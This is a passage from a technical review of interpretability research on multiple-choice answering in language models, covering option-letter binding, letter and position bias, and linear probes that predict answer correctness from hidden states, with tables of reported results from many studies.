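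The whole state at the line break after an option also carries some information about the option's letter. Swapping the letters changes white's letter from A to B but leaves everything else about it the same, including its place. Copying in the state from the line break after "(A) white" then brings Llama's answer back to A, with a faithfulness of 1.02.

Patching the second probe's directions, by contrast, had almost no effect at the last line break or at "Answer", even when the right option had moved to a different place. The effect rose sharply at the final "(". So the probe can read the winning position early, but the model may not use that early signal. The model could instead draw on the separate scores at the four line breaks once it reaches the answer position. That would fit both sets of results, but Wong and colleagues did not test it. They studied only two fairly small models and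 one prompt format.

### Do the options become distinguishable only after a bottleneck?

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, a paper from November, describes the hidden states of a whole prompt at once. For a prompt of T tokens, the method subtracts the average hidden state from the state at each position and then compares every pair of positions:

C_ij = (1/D) h̃_i · h̃_j

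Here h̃_i is the centered hidden state at position i, and D is its dimension. The result is a T-by-T grid for each layer, called a token covariance map. A grid entry is positive when the hidden states at its two positions differ from the average in similar ways. Each row and column corresponds to a token, so blocks of the grid show how the question relates to an option, or how one option relates to another.

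Eliasof summarizes each map by its effective rank, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the share of the total variation along the map's i-th independent direction. The exponent is the same entropy formula used for output distributions. Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10, and a single dominant direction gives a value close to 1.

In 99.97% of 19,880 cases across 14 models and 12 benchmarks, the effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose again. Eliasof calls this minimum a bottleneck. It is absent in an untrained model and develops during training. It still appears in 91% of cases when each token's state is scaled to the same length, so a few unusually long vectors cannot explain all of it.

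To see when the right option stands out, Eliasof scored the options at nine depths by the average log-probability of their text. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy peaked 74% of the way through the network, well after the bottleneck at 11%. That is quite early for a bottleneck that Eliasof places in the "middle" layers. Because the scores use each option's text, the 74% figure applies to judging the options and doesn't show when the model matches its choice to a letter.

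The bottleneck seems to occur even when the model isn't choosing an answer. Asking the model to inspect the options rather than select one left the compressed layers almost unchanged, and a similar dip occurs when models write free text. The later layers depend more on the options, since replacing the options with placeholders weakened the relations between them in those layers.

Eliasof also replaced one option with another of the same token length and copied only the replacement's hidden states into the original prompt at the bottleneck. The replacement became the model's top choice in about 10% of cases, so information about individual options at least sometimes survives the compression and affects the choice. A cruder intervention, keeping only the strongest quarter of the map's directions, lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. But random noise of the same size disturbed the late relations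 between options at least as much, so those particular directions may not be special.

### Letter and position bias

If a model judges options and produces letters in separate steps, a preference for certain letters can change the answer without changing the judgment. Suppose B is correct and the content of the options favors it over A by 0.3 logits, but the model has a fixed preference of 0.5 logits for the letter A, regardless of A's content. The model then picks A by 0.2 logits. If the two texts are swapped, the content and the letter preference both favor A, and the model picks the correct option by 0.8 logits. A fixed preference should matter most when the content favors one option only slightly.

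Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, found that pattern in the outputs of 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each text appeared once at every letter. A model that always picks the same text then spreads its answers evenly over the letters, and only questions on which its choice changes can make the totals uneven. From this they derive an exact identity:

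unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

Unevenness and skew are both standard deviations of the letters' shares, but skew covers only the questions on which the chosen text changes with the order of the options. The flip rate is the fraction of questions on which this happens. For example, if a model flips on 40% of four-option questions and answers A every time on those, its skew is 0.433 and its overall unevenness is 0.4 × 0.433 = 0.173. A model that flips on 80% of questions with half the skew has the same overall unevenness, though its answers are much less stable.

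The skew follows the model's average preference for each letter. The flip rate falls steeply as accuracy rises, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The gap between the two leading options separates questions that flip from those that don't, with a median AUROC of 0.85, and it does so even among questions that the model gets wrong in every order.

Corrections confirm that a fixed letter preference is only part of the problem. The PriDe method estimates that preference on a small sample and divides it out. It reduced the variation in accuracy across correct-answer letters from 16.7 to 9.6 percentage points, but the flip rate hardly changed. Combining the probabilities from an order and its reverse removed about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model always gave the same wrong answer rose by 6.2 points. Many flips therefore come from questions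 on which the model does not clearly favor the right answer, and better binding would not help there. Ok and colleagues studied only outputs, so their results do not show which internal step produces the remaining flips.

Rotating the texts also cannot separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. *PageRecall* (2026) reports that a system for answering questions about scientific literature chose D on 22 of 50 questions. D was always the last option, so either preference would explain the count. Distinguishing them requires changing the labels while keeping the order, as Wong and colleagues did in their probing experiment.

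Some experiments suggest that changing the labels affects binding, the step where a model links its choice to a label. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to answer with capital letters, then changed the labels on a reading test. Accuracy fell from 76.1% with capitals to 67.4% with lowercase letters and 59.3% with symbols. The questions and options stayed the same, so the model probably lost accuracy in binding. Retraining with lowercase letters raised accuracy only to 69.2%, so capitals seem to have an advantage that predates the fine-tuning. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified four attention heads that copy option labels in the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL. The labels in use affect how strongly these heads favor one option over the others.

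*One Bias After Another* (2026) provides causal evidence that position can distort a judgment in reward models, which score answers for use in training other models. Removing the directions that encode the position of the selected answer greatly reduced position bias in DeBERTa, reduced it modestly on some tests in two larger models, and made no significant difference in two others. These models score a completed answer rather than produce a letter, so the result may not carry over to ordinary question answering.

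Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, make the strongest case that models can identify the right option in their middle layers and still output the wrong letter. They looked for attention heads in those layers that match the answer position to the line break after the right option, and read the choice from that match, ignoring the letters. In Llama 3.1 8B, choices read from the best head were 64.0% accurate on HellaSwag, compared with 39.2% for the model's own output. Disabling all such heads reduced the model's accuracy almost to chance, while disabling the same number of random heads did not, so the model depends on the matching heads for its answers.

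That gap depends heavily on the setup. Tulchinskii and colleagues picked the best head using a small set of labeled questions, an advantage the model's output did not have. Their prompts contained no instructions and included two extra options that were never correct, "None of the above" and "I don't know". Adding worked examples to the prompt or correcting for the model's preference for certain letters narrowed the gap. On MMLU, the best head beat the output by only 3.4 points in Llama 3.1 8B and did slightly worse than the output in Llama 3 70B.

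Binding can also fail in tasks without lettered options. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, asked models to recall which obligation a prompt had assigned to which entity. On the questions the models got wrong, a probe recovered the right pairing about 32% of the time, compared with a baseline of 12.5%. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) stresses that such a probe is not the model's own readout. Even so, steering the models towards the pairing the probe decoded, without using the true answer, raised accuracy in all eight models, by an average of 17 percentage points.

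## At which layers and tokens can a correct answer be told from a wrong one?

A model can choose an option and link it to the right letter, yet still be wrong. To find a signal for correctness, researchers compare the hidden states from questions a model gets right with those from questions it gets wrong. The two groups usually separate best between the middle of the model's layers and about 70% of the way through them, and less well in the final layer. The hidden state at the end of a question predicts moderately well whether the model will answer correctly. Hidden states at the tokens that state or complete the answer are usually better predictors.

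### How to build a correctness probe

A correctness probe can either predict from the last token of the question whether the model will answer correctly, or classify an answer already in the text as right or wrong, using a token in or after that answer. A probe on the last question token cannot distinguish between several answers sampled for the same question, because the hidden state it reads is the same for all of them. At best it estimates the model's chance of answering that question correctly.

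The labels for a forecast come from running the model. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) had each model answer once, always taking the most probable token, and compared the result with a reference answer. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sampled 32 answers per question and trained the probe to output the share that were right. A question that the model gets right 15 times out of 32 has a target of 0.47, which gives the probe more information than a single right-or-wrong label.

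The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract group averages, as for a steering vector. With μ_c and μ_i as the averages for correct and incorrect answers, and μ as the point halfway between them, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compute

w = μ_c − μ_i

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) before correct answers and (1, 1) before incorrect ones. Then w is (2, 0) and μ is (2, 1). A new hidden state of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the correct side. Its second number doesn't affect the score because both groups average 1 there.

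The researcher repeats this at every layer and picks the best one. With dozens of layers, some will look good by luck, so the final test should use different questions from those used to choose the layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions just for this choice. They then tested the direction on other datasets too, because a probe can do well on new questions from the dataset it was trained on by learning that dataset's quirks.

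### Forecasting success before the first token

They tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using only open-ended questions, which leave little room for lucky guesses. They fitted the direction on TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and applied it unchanged to five other sets. These ask for the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, the results of simple sums, the winners of Olympic gold medals, and the answers to grade-school maths word problems (GSM8K). In every model, the AUROC on TriviaQA was low in the early layers and levelled off around the midpoint. The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer.

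| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Simple sums | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
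| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The direction needs few examples. About 160 questions gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full training set of 48,540.

To check whether the probe was just detecting questions that look easy, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on a numerical summary of each question's text from a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers did better than the probe on TriviaQA itself in five of the six models. On birth years, cities and sums they did worse in every model, so the hidden state carries something that transfers better than the wording of the question. But on the medal questions, the text classifier did better than the probe in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.62 against 0.59), and on simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did better than the probe (0.91 against 0.84).

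Kazei found a smaller advantage in Qwen3-1.7B, where the hidden state improved correctness predictions by about 3 percentage points or less over the best classifier built from the prompt, including its difficulty category. Kazei gives one reason to expect weak results, which is that correctness depends on the world as well as on the model, and a model need not represent that relation.

The trivia direction predicts correctness well on simple sums, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, but fails on GSM8K, whose word problems take several steps. The result on simple sums counts against the suggestion by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues that factual and arithmetic correctness may have different directions. The failure on GSM8K may arise partly because the model has not yet done the working when the question ends, but this cannot fully explain it, because a direction fitted on GSM8K itself gave a reasonable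 forecast from the same token. Either the model represents its chances of solving word problems along a different direction, or the GSM8K probe relies on cues such as the length of the problem.

Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to answer in a set format. These replies scored low on the correctness direction, partly because the training labels counted them as incorrect. But they scored even lower than ordinary wrong answers, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent confidence.

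Their examples from Mistral 7B fit that reading. The highest-scoring correct answers on birth years were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The highest-scoring wrong answers included 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. A direction that tracked only how familiar the person is would produce much the same ranking, and it might work nearly as well for forecasting.

### Does the forecast come from the same place as the answer?

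Teplica and colleagues tested whether models have separate machinery for estimating their confidence. They trained "I know" probes on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, then used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", they replaced the embeddings of the name with zeros, which lowers both the probability of the right answer and the probe's confidence. They then restored one hidden state at a time from a run with the name intact and measured how much the probability and the confidence each recovered.

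If the answer and the confidence depend on the same parts of the model, each restoration should recover the same share of both:

(m_restored − m_damaged) / (m_clean − m_damaged) = (p_restored − p_damaged) / (p_clean − p_damaged)

Here m is the probability of the right answer's first token and p is the probe's output. Suppose the damage lowers m from 0.8 to 0.2 and p from 0.9 to 0.3. A restoration that brings m halfway back, to 0.5, should also bring p halfway back, to 0.6.

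For the question about Badawi, nearly the same locations mattered for the probe's confidence and the probability of the right answer. But for "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence while making the right answer, also "Google", less likely than it was in the damaged run. Such mismatches were common when the answer appeared in the question. Accuracy and probe confidence still largely responded to the same interventions, including ones that removed the output of whole attention or multilayer perceptron blocks. Teplica and colleagues conclude that, for recalled facts, confidence comes mainly from the process that produces the answer.

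Some overlap was almost guaranteed, because the probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question, and the model computes the first token of its answer from that same state. Questions that a model gets confidently wrong would be a harder test, but the tracing has to leave them out because the undamaged run gives the right answer too little probability to trace.

### Judging an answer that is already there

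For a judgement, the researcher can supply both right and wrong answers to the same question. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used this to compare two ways of building a correctness direction. They took the hidden state h(Q, A) at the last token of a question followed by an answer, scaled it to length 1, and computed

d_empty = h(Q, correct) − h(Q, no answer)

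d_wrong = h(Q, correct) − average of h(Q, wrong)

They averaged each difference over 50 questions to get a direction. To answer a new question, they scored every option by the dot product of its hidden state with that direction and picked the option with the highest score.

The next table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25%. The last column shows the accuracy when the chosen option is the one whose text has the highest average log-probability per token under the model.

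| Model | Correct minus empty | Correct minus wrong | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.1% | 44.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 61.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.6% | 66.5% | 44.4% |

Subtracting the empty answer fails because adding any answer, right or wrong, changes the hidden state in much the same way. Suppose every answer moves the state by about 10 units along one axis and by 1 unit along another, up if the answer is right and down if it is wrong. The correct-minus-empty direction is then (10, 1). If answers are scored by their dot product with this direction, a right answer that moves the state by (10, 1) scores 101, but a wrong one that moves it by (10.5, −1) scores 104. Subtracting the wrong answers instead cancels the shared change and leaves (0, 2), which ranks the two correctly.

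In these models, the correct-minus-empty direction is also about three to six times as consistent from question to question as the other direction. Consistency alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction captures correctness.

In all five models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, which ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters, the best layer was between 56% and 70% of the way through the network. Accuracy declined towards the output. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for instance, it fell from 60.6% at 70% of the depth to 49.0% at 90%. But the team searched only from about 60% of the depth onwards, and in Llama-3.2-1B the best layer was the earliest one they tried, so the results provide little evidence about the first half of the network.

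The results for one layer of Llama-3.2-1B look faulty. Picking the highest-scoring option there was correct 53.2% of the time, and picking the lowest-scoring one was correct 54.0% of the time. With one right answer per question, these figures can't add up to more than 100% unless many options tie.

Armstrong and colleagues have since revised the paper and retitled it *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The original version argued that models hold much more information about correctness than their outputs use. In the revision, which covers 12 models, the direction does worse in all 36 comparisons than the best baseline taken from the model's output on lettered options. The original baseline scored the text of each option without showing the model the alternatives, so a right answer could score below a wrong one because it was awkwardly worded. Much of the apparent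 gain from the hidden states therefore came from a weak baseline.

In other comparisons, hidden states also add a modest amount of information beyond output-based predictors. They added 0.002 to 0.06 AUROC in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), and Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60% of the probe signal on average. The contrast between the two directions doesn't depend on the baseline, so it still holds after the revision and can inform how probes are built.

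Even in the original version, the direction did not help a model choose among its own answers. On TriviaQA, the researchers let a model write five answers to each question and used the direction from the science questions to pick one. Accuracy went from 36.0% to 35.3%, although a perfect choice would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues blame the format, since the direction came from short, tidy answers and the model wrote longer ones. A wrong option written by an examiner may also be easier to recognise than a mistake the model has just made.

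### Which token carries the most information?

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues compared probes on the last token of the prompt, the last token of the reply and the tokens that state the answer itself. The probes worked best on the tokens that state the answer, such as those of "Canberra" in "The capital is Canberra, a planned city". However, locating these tokens requires either the correct answer, which a detector does not have, or a second model, as Wang, Cao and colleagues note in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026).

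Wang and colleagues instead use the last token of the reply's first sentence, since models often answer there. This worked better than the last token of the whole reply across five sets of questions. The gain was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than for Mistral-7B-Instruct, because Llama often kept writing until the 30-token limit, while Mistral usually stopped after one sentence. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", wrote that both were American, and finished with "So the answer is yes".

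Cutting replies after the first sentence also improved detectors that use only the output's text or probabilities. Part of the benefit must therefore come from removing the rambling that follows, rather than from the hidden state at the end of that sentence.

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, compared probes at the end of the prompt with probes at the end of the answer in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about supplied passages. Singh trained the probes on English or Hindi and tested them on Hinglish, a mixture of the two. AUROC was higher at the end of the answer for all six combinations of model and training language, by between 0.01 and 0.06.

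The exact figures deserve little weight. Mistral gave a faithful answer to less than 1% of the 2,242 Hinglish questions, so its AUROC depends on at most about 20 positive cases. The AUROC in these tests also levelled off within the first few layers, far earlier than in the trivia experiments. Features of the text, such as its language or the difficulty of the passage, could explain part of the AUROC.

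For long answers, there may be no single best token position for telling correct from wrong. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on picking the working program from four candidates. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external software libraries, averaging the hidden states over the whole program gave 71 to 77% accuracy, compared with 48 to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, a set of self-contained programming problems, the last token did better, with 65 to 75% accuracy compared with 50 to 64% for the average.

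### Why is the final layer often not the best?

Earlier layers give better results for both forecasts and judgements. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, fitted a forecasting probe at each layer for 16 datasets. In Mistral-7B, average accuracy peaked at layer 17 of 32 and declined gradually on either side. Instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions, and their best layers came earlier. Wang and colleagues found that the best layer was an intermediate one in every case they show, though its position varied with the model and the dataset.

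The last layers instead prepare the prediction of the next token, which at the end of an answer may be a full stop, a line break or the start of another sentence. That prediction depends little on whether the answer was right. Csordás and colleagues found that the last few layers also make large additions to the residual stream, and additions about wording can obscure a small difference between right and wrong answers. The information may well still be there, but it will be harder to detect with a probe trained on a few hundred examples.

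Wang and colleagues tested several explanations by turning each into a rule for choosing a layer. For example, if middle layers are good because they hold the richest information, the layer with the most varied hidden states should be best. None of the existing rules worked consistently.

Their own rule uses intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways hidden states vary across examples. They estimate it by comparing r₁ and r₂, the distances from each hidden state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In many dimensions, the second neighbour is only slightly farther than the first. In theory, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/d for d dimensions, so an average of 0.1 suggests about 10 dimensions.

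Intrinsic dimension tends to peak in the middle layers and again near the output, where the peak is often higher. Wang and colleagues propose that the middle peak reflects the meaning of the text, while the late one reflects details of wording that return as the model prepares the next token. Choosing the first sustained peak gave an average AUROC of 0.725 in Llama and 0.853 in Mistral, compared with 0.684 and 0.807 for the highest peak.

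That fits their explanation, but simply training a probe at each layer and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out examples gave 0.725 and 0.846, almost the same scores as the new rule. The new rule had a clearer advantage on two tests of whether summaries were accurate. It is a convenient way to find a good layer without labels, but it gives at best indirect evidence of why that layer is good.

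### One correctness direction or many?

Cohen and colleagues found little sign that models have a general representation of correctness, which would let a direction fitted on one kind of question work on others. Probes fitted on different datasets pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and a probe that worked on its own dataset often fell to near chance on the rest. The main exceptions were the factual datasets and the maths word problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe fitted on any of three maths datasets worked on the other two.

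The trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues transferred much better, though part of the disagreement may come from the metrics used. Cohen and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on the cut-off learned from the original dataset. If all the scores on a new dataset shift upwards by the same amount, the probe may label every answer incorrect even though it still separates correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly by rank. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so it would not drop.

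How well a direction transfers also depends on the data used to fit it. The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted on narrower datasets, such as medals, were mostly unrelated to each other and transferred unevenly. TriviaQA covers many topics, so a probe trained on it is less able to rely on cues specific to one topic. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, had the most consistent direction across datasets, but one large model is weak evidence that size matters.

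A large angle between two estimated directions is hard to interpret, because random error in the estimates can produce it. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose the model has only one direction, and two estimates of it each contain random error three times as long as the true part. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the errors are almost perpendicular to each other and to the true direction, so the cosine between the estimates is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and they look unrelated.

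Something like this may have happened in the first version of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues. It reported that directions from ARC-Challenge, the MMLU exam and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were nearly perpendicular in most models. Yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on MMLU biology by about 20 percentage points in two small models, compared with using log-probability, while directions fitted on very few MMLU examples raised it by at most 8 points. The revised version instead finds that the directions from knowledge benchmarks agree.

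TruthfulQA remains the exception. In the first version, the ARC direction improved TruthfulQA accuracy by 5 to 13 points in three small models, compared with 38 to 45 for a direction fitted on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues originally interpreted this as evidence of a separate representation of calibrated truthfulness. But wrong answers on this test tend to be popular, confident claims, and right ones cautious, so a direction fitted on it could reflect an answer's tone rather than its truth.

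The evidence favours a partly shared direction for factual recall questions. This direction does not extend reliably to multi-step problems, TruthfulQA or HellaSwag. On HellaSwag, the ARC direction did 11 to 27 points worse than log-probability.

### What does a correctness direction learn from code?

Programs make it easier to test what such a direction captures, because running tests shows whether most of them work and researchers can make a correct program wrong by changing one detail. Ribeiro and colleagues first tried 576 combinations of model, benchmark, training data and method. The only choice that consistently helped on both benchmarks was to use the difference between the averages for right and wrong programs instead of the main axis of variation between them. That axis may be unrelated to correctness.

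Directions fitted on one source of programs often failed on another. On BigCodeBench, average accuracy was 52% with training examples from the same benchmark, 35% with examples from another, and 22% with artificial tasks, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On HumanEval, the figures were 50%, 43% and 42%.

In the usual training pairs, the correct program is the benchmark's own solution and the wrong one is a failed attempt by a language model. The two can differ in length, style and variable names as well as correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore built pairs in which a single edit breaks the correct program, for example by replacing a plus with a minus, and expected these pairs to give a sharper correctness direction.

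| Benchmark | Single-edit training, tested on single-edit pairs | Single-edit training, choosing among four programs | Ordinary training, choosing among four programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, the new direction could detect a planted fault but could not choose a working program. This was partly because the layer that best separated the single-edit pairs worked poorly for the four-way test. Selecting the layer on benchmark examples instead raised the score from 19.6% to 32.9%. Even at the best possible layer, the direction reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for ordinary training.

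Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that spotting a fault in a near-copy and judging independent attempts are different abilities. Another explanation is that the ordinary direction may partly learn to tell a benchmark's polished solution from a language model's attempt, a distinction it can't use when both programs in a training pair have the same origin. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test the directions on correct and incorrect programs written by the same model.

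## Do hidden states reveal more about correctness than the output and the question do?

Hidden states usually add some information about correctness beyond what the output and the question provide, but much less than a probe's AUROC suggests. The probe may have recovered the model's confidence, which the output already shows. It may also have learned to recognise hard questions, which a classifier can often do from the text alone.

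Researchers disagree about how much hidden states reveal about correctness beyond what the output and the question show. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) argues that models encode more facts than they express, and reports an average gap of 40%. By contrast, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Several other papers find that a good measure taken from the output predicts correctness nearly as well as a probe of the hidden states.

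The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden state at that position, so that state contains at least as much information about correctness as the probabilities do. Researchers disagree about how much more a probe can extract in practice.

### Early disagreements between probes and outputs

In 2023, the usual evidence for hidden knowledge was that probes answered questions slightly more accurately than the models did. Some researchers compared this gap to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how probes and outputs disagreed in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On two-way science questions, GPT-J's own probabilities favoured the right answer 84.1% of the time, compared with 88.6% for a linear probe on its final layer. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, the model was at chance and the probe reached 71.0%.

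In most disagreements between the probe and the output, one of the two was unsure. They were often confident in opposite answers only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Such conflicts should have been common if the models had represented the truth clearly and then stated the opposite. On the science questions, a weighted average of the probe and the output reached 90.5% with GPT-J, so each had some information that the other lacked.

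The comparison also favoured the probe, because it had been trained on labelled examples and the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question-answer pairs, the fine-tuned model's output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK. The probe still led by 1.7 points on yes-or-no questions. Some of what looked like hidden knowledge therefore probably came from the probe's training.

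Many early tests were also too easy. One well-known probe from 2023 was trained on statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model would be unlikely to write. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the probe's results and then made the test harder in two steps. The figures below are for Llama 2 7B at layer 16 of 32.

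| Test statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original true and false statements | 83% |
| False statements that the model finds plausible, original training | 74% |
| The model's own answers to TriviaQA, retrained on such answers | 59% |

For the last test, Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in about five of ten attempts. These questions were about equally hard for the model, so the probe could not use difficulty as a cue. But this also limited the test to facts that the model had only partly learned, where any signal of truth would be weak. The drop to 59% could come from the loss of the difficulty cue or from the weaker signal.

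### How Gekhman and colleagues measure hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how well a score ranks possible answers. For one question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score based on its hidden states gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

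The three output scores tested are the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). P(True) is the probability of the token "True" when the model is shown an answer and asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

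| Candidate | Correct? | Generation probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By generation probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. P(True) gets 5/8, because the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" does not count as a correct ranking. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1. But K measures only the order of the scores, and the probe gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct. As a yes-or-no classifier, it would reject every candidate.

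The full study used 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models, had another model mark them, and added the reference answer when it was missing. The probe had the highest average K for every model and type of question. Its relative gap over the best output score was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama (a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be 40%). In a smaller test with 200 answers per question, the gap was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B.

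P(True) was always the best of the output scores, so the models could often identify a correct answer that they were unlikely to generate. Researchers can see this without a probe.

In 56% of questions, all 1,000 of the model's samples were wrong. Most surprisingly, in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. A probe that had only learned which answers are likely would have ranked these answers low. Luck is also an unlikely explanation unless there were few distinct wrong answers, since random scores would rank the right answer above 50 wrong ones only 1 time in 51.

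Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only slightly. Taking the most probable token at each step gave 21.2% accuracy, choosing from the 1,000 samples by generation probability gave 22.3%, and choosing by the probe gave 23.7%. At least one sample was correct for 44.3% of questions, so choosing by the probe gave a wrong answer for nearly half of the questions where a correct one was available.

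This is still the best evidence for hidden knowledge. K compares answers to the same question, so a probe gains nothing by recognising hard questions. No subject or answer from the training questions appears in the test questions, so the probe could not rely on memorised facts. The weakness is that the probe was trained on labelled answers, while the output scores had no training. Gekhman and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because a better probe might reveal more knowledge, but a better output score might also reveal more, which would shrink the gap.

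### What do hidden states add to a strong output baseline?

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang gave the output side the same training as the probe. Their baseline combines five kinds of information: the answer itself, surface features such as length, the text, the prompt, and the model's probabilities together with its agreement across repeated samples. They trained a classifier on each kind and another to combine the five scores. They then added the score of a hidden-state classifier, which read a layer 70% of the way through the network, and measured

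gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden state) − AUROC(baseline)

Both tasks are about cybersecurity. In the open-ended task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and must give its catalogue identifier. The multiple-choice task consists of ordinary exam questions.

| Task and model | Output baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
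| Open-ended, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The hidden state alone performs best in the open-ended task, but it adds least there because the output baseline is already close to perfect. For example, if the baseline correctly orders 98 of 100 pairs of one wrong and one right response, adding a probe that orders 94 correctly on its own can fix at most two pairs.

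The baseline does so well partly because the task is closer to detecting made-up identifiers than to judging answers. A response counts as wrong only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique passes. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.983.

The near-perfect baseline also makes the two tasks look more different than they are. 1 minus AUROC is the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order. Adding hidden states removed about 14% of these wrongly ordered pairs on the open-ended task in both models. On multiple choice, it removed 16% in Qwen and 24% in Llama.

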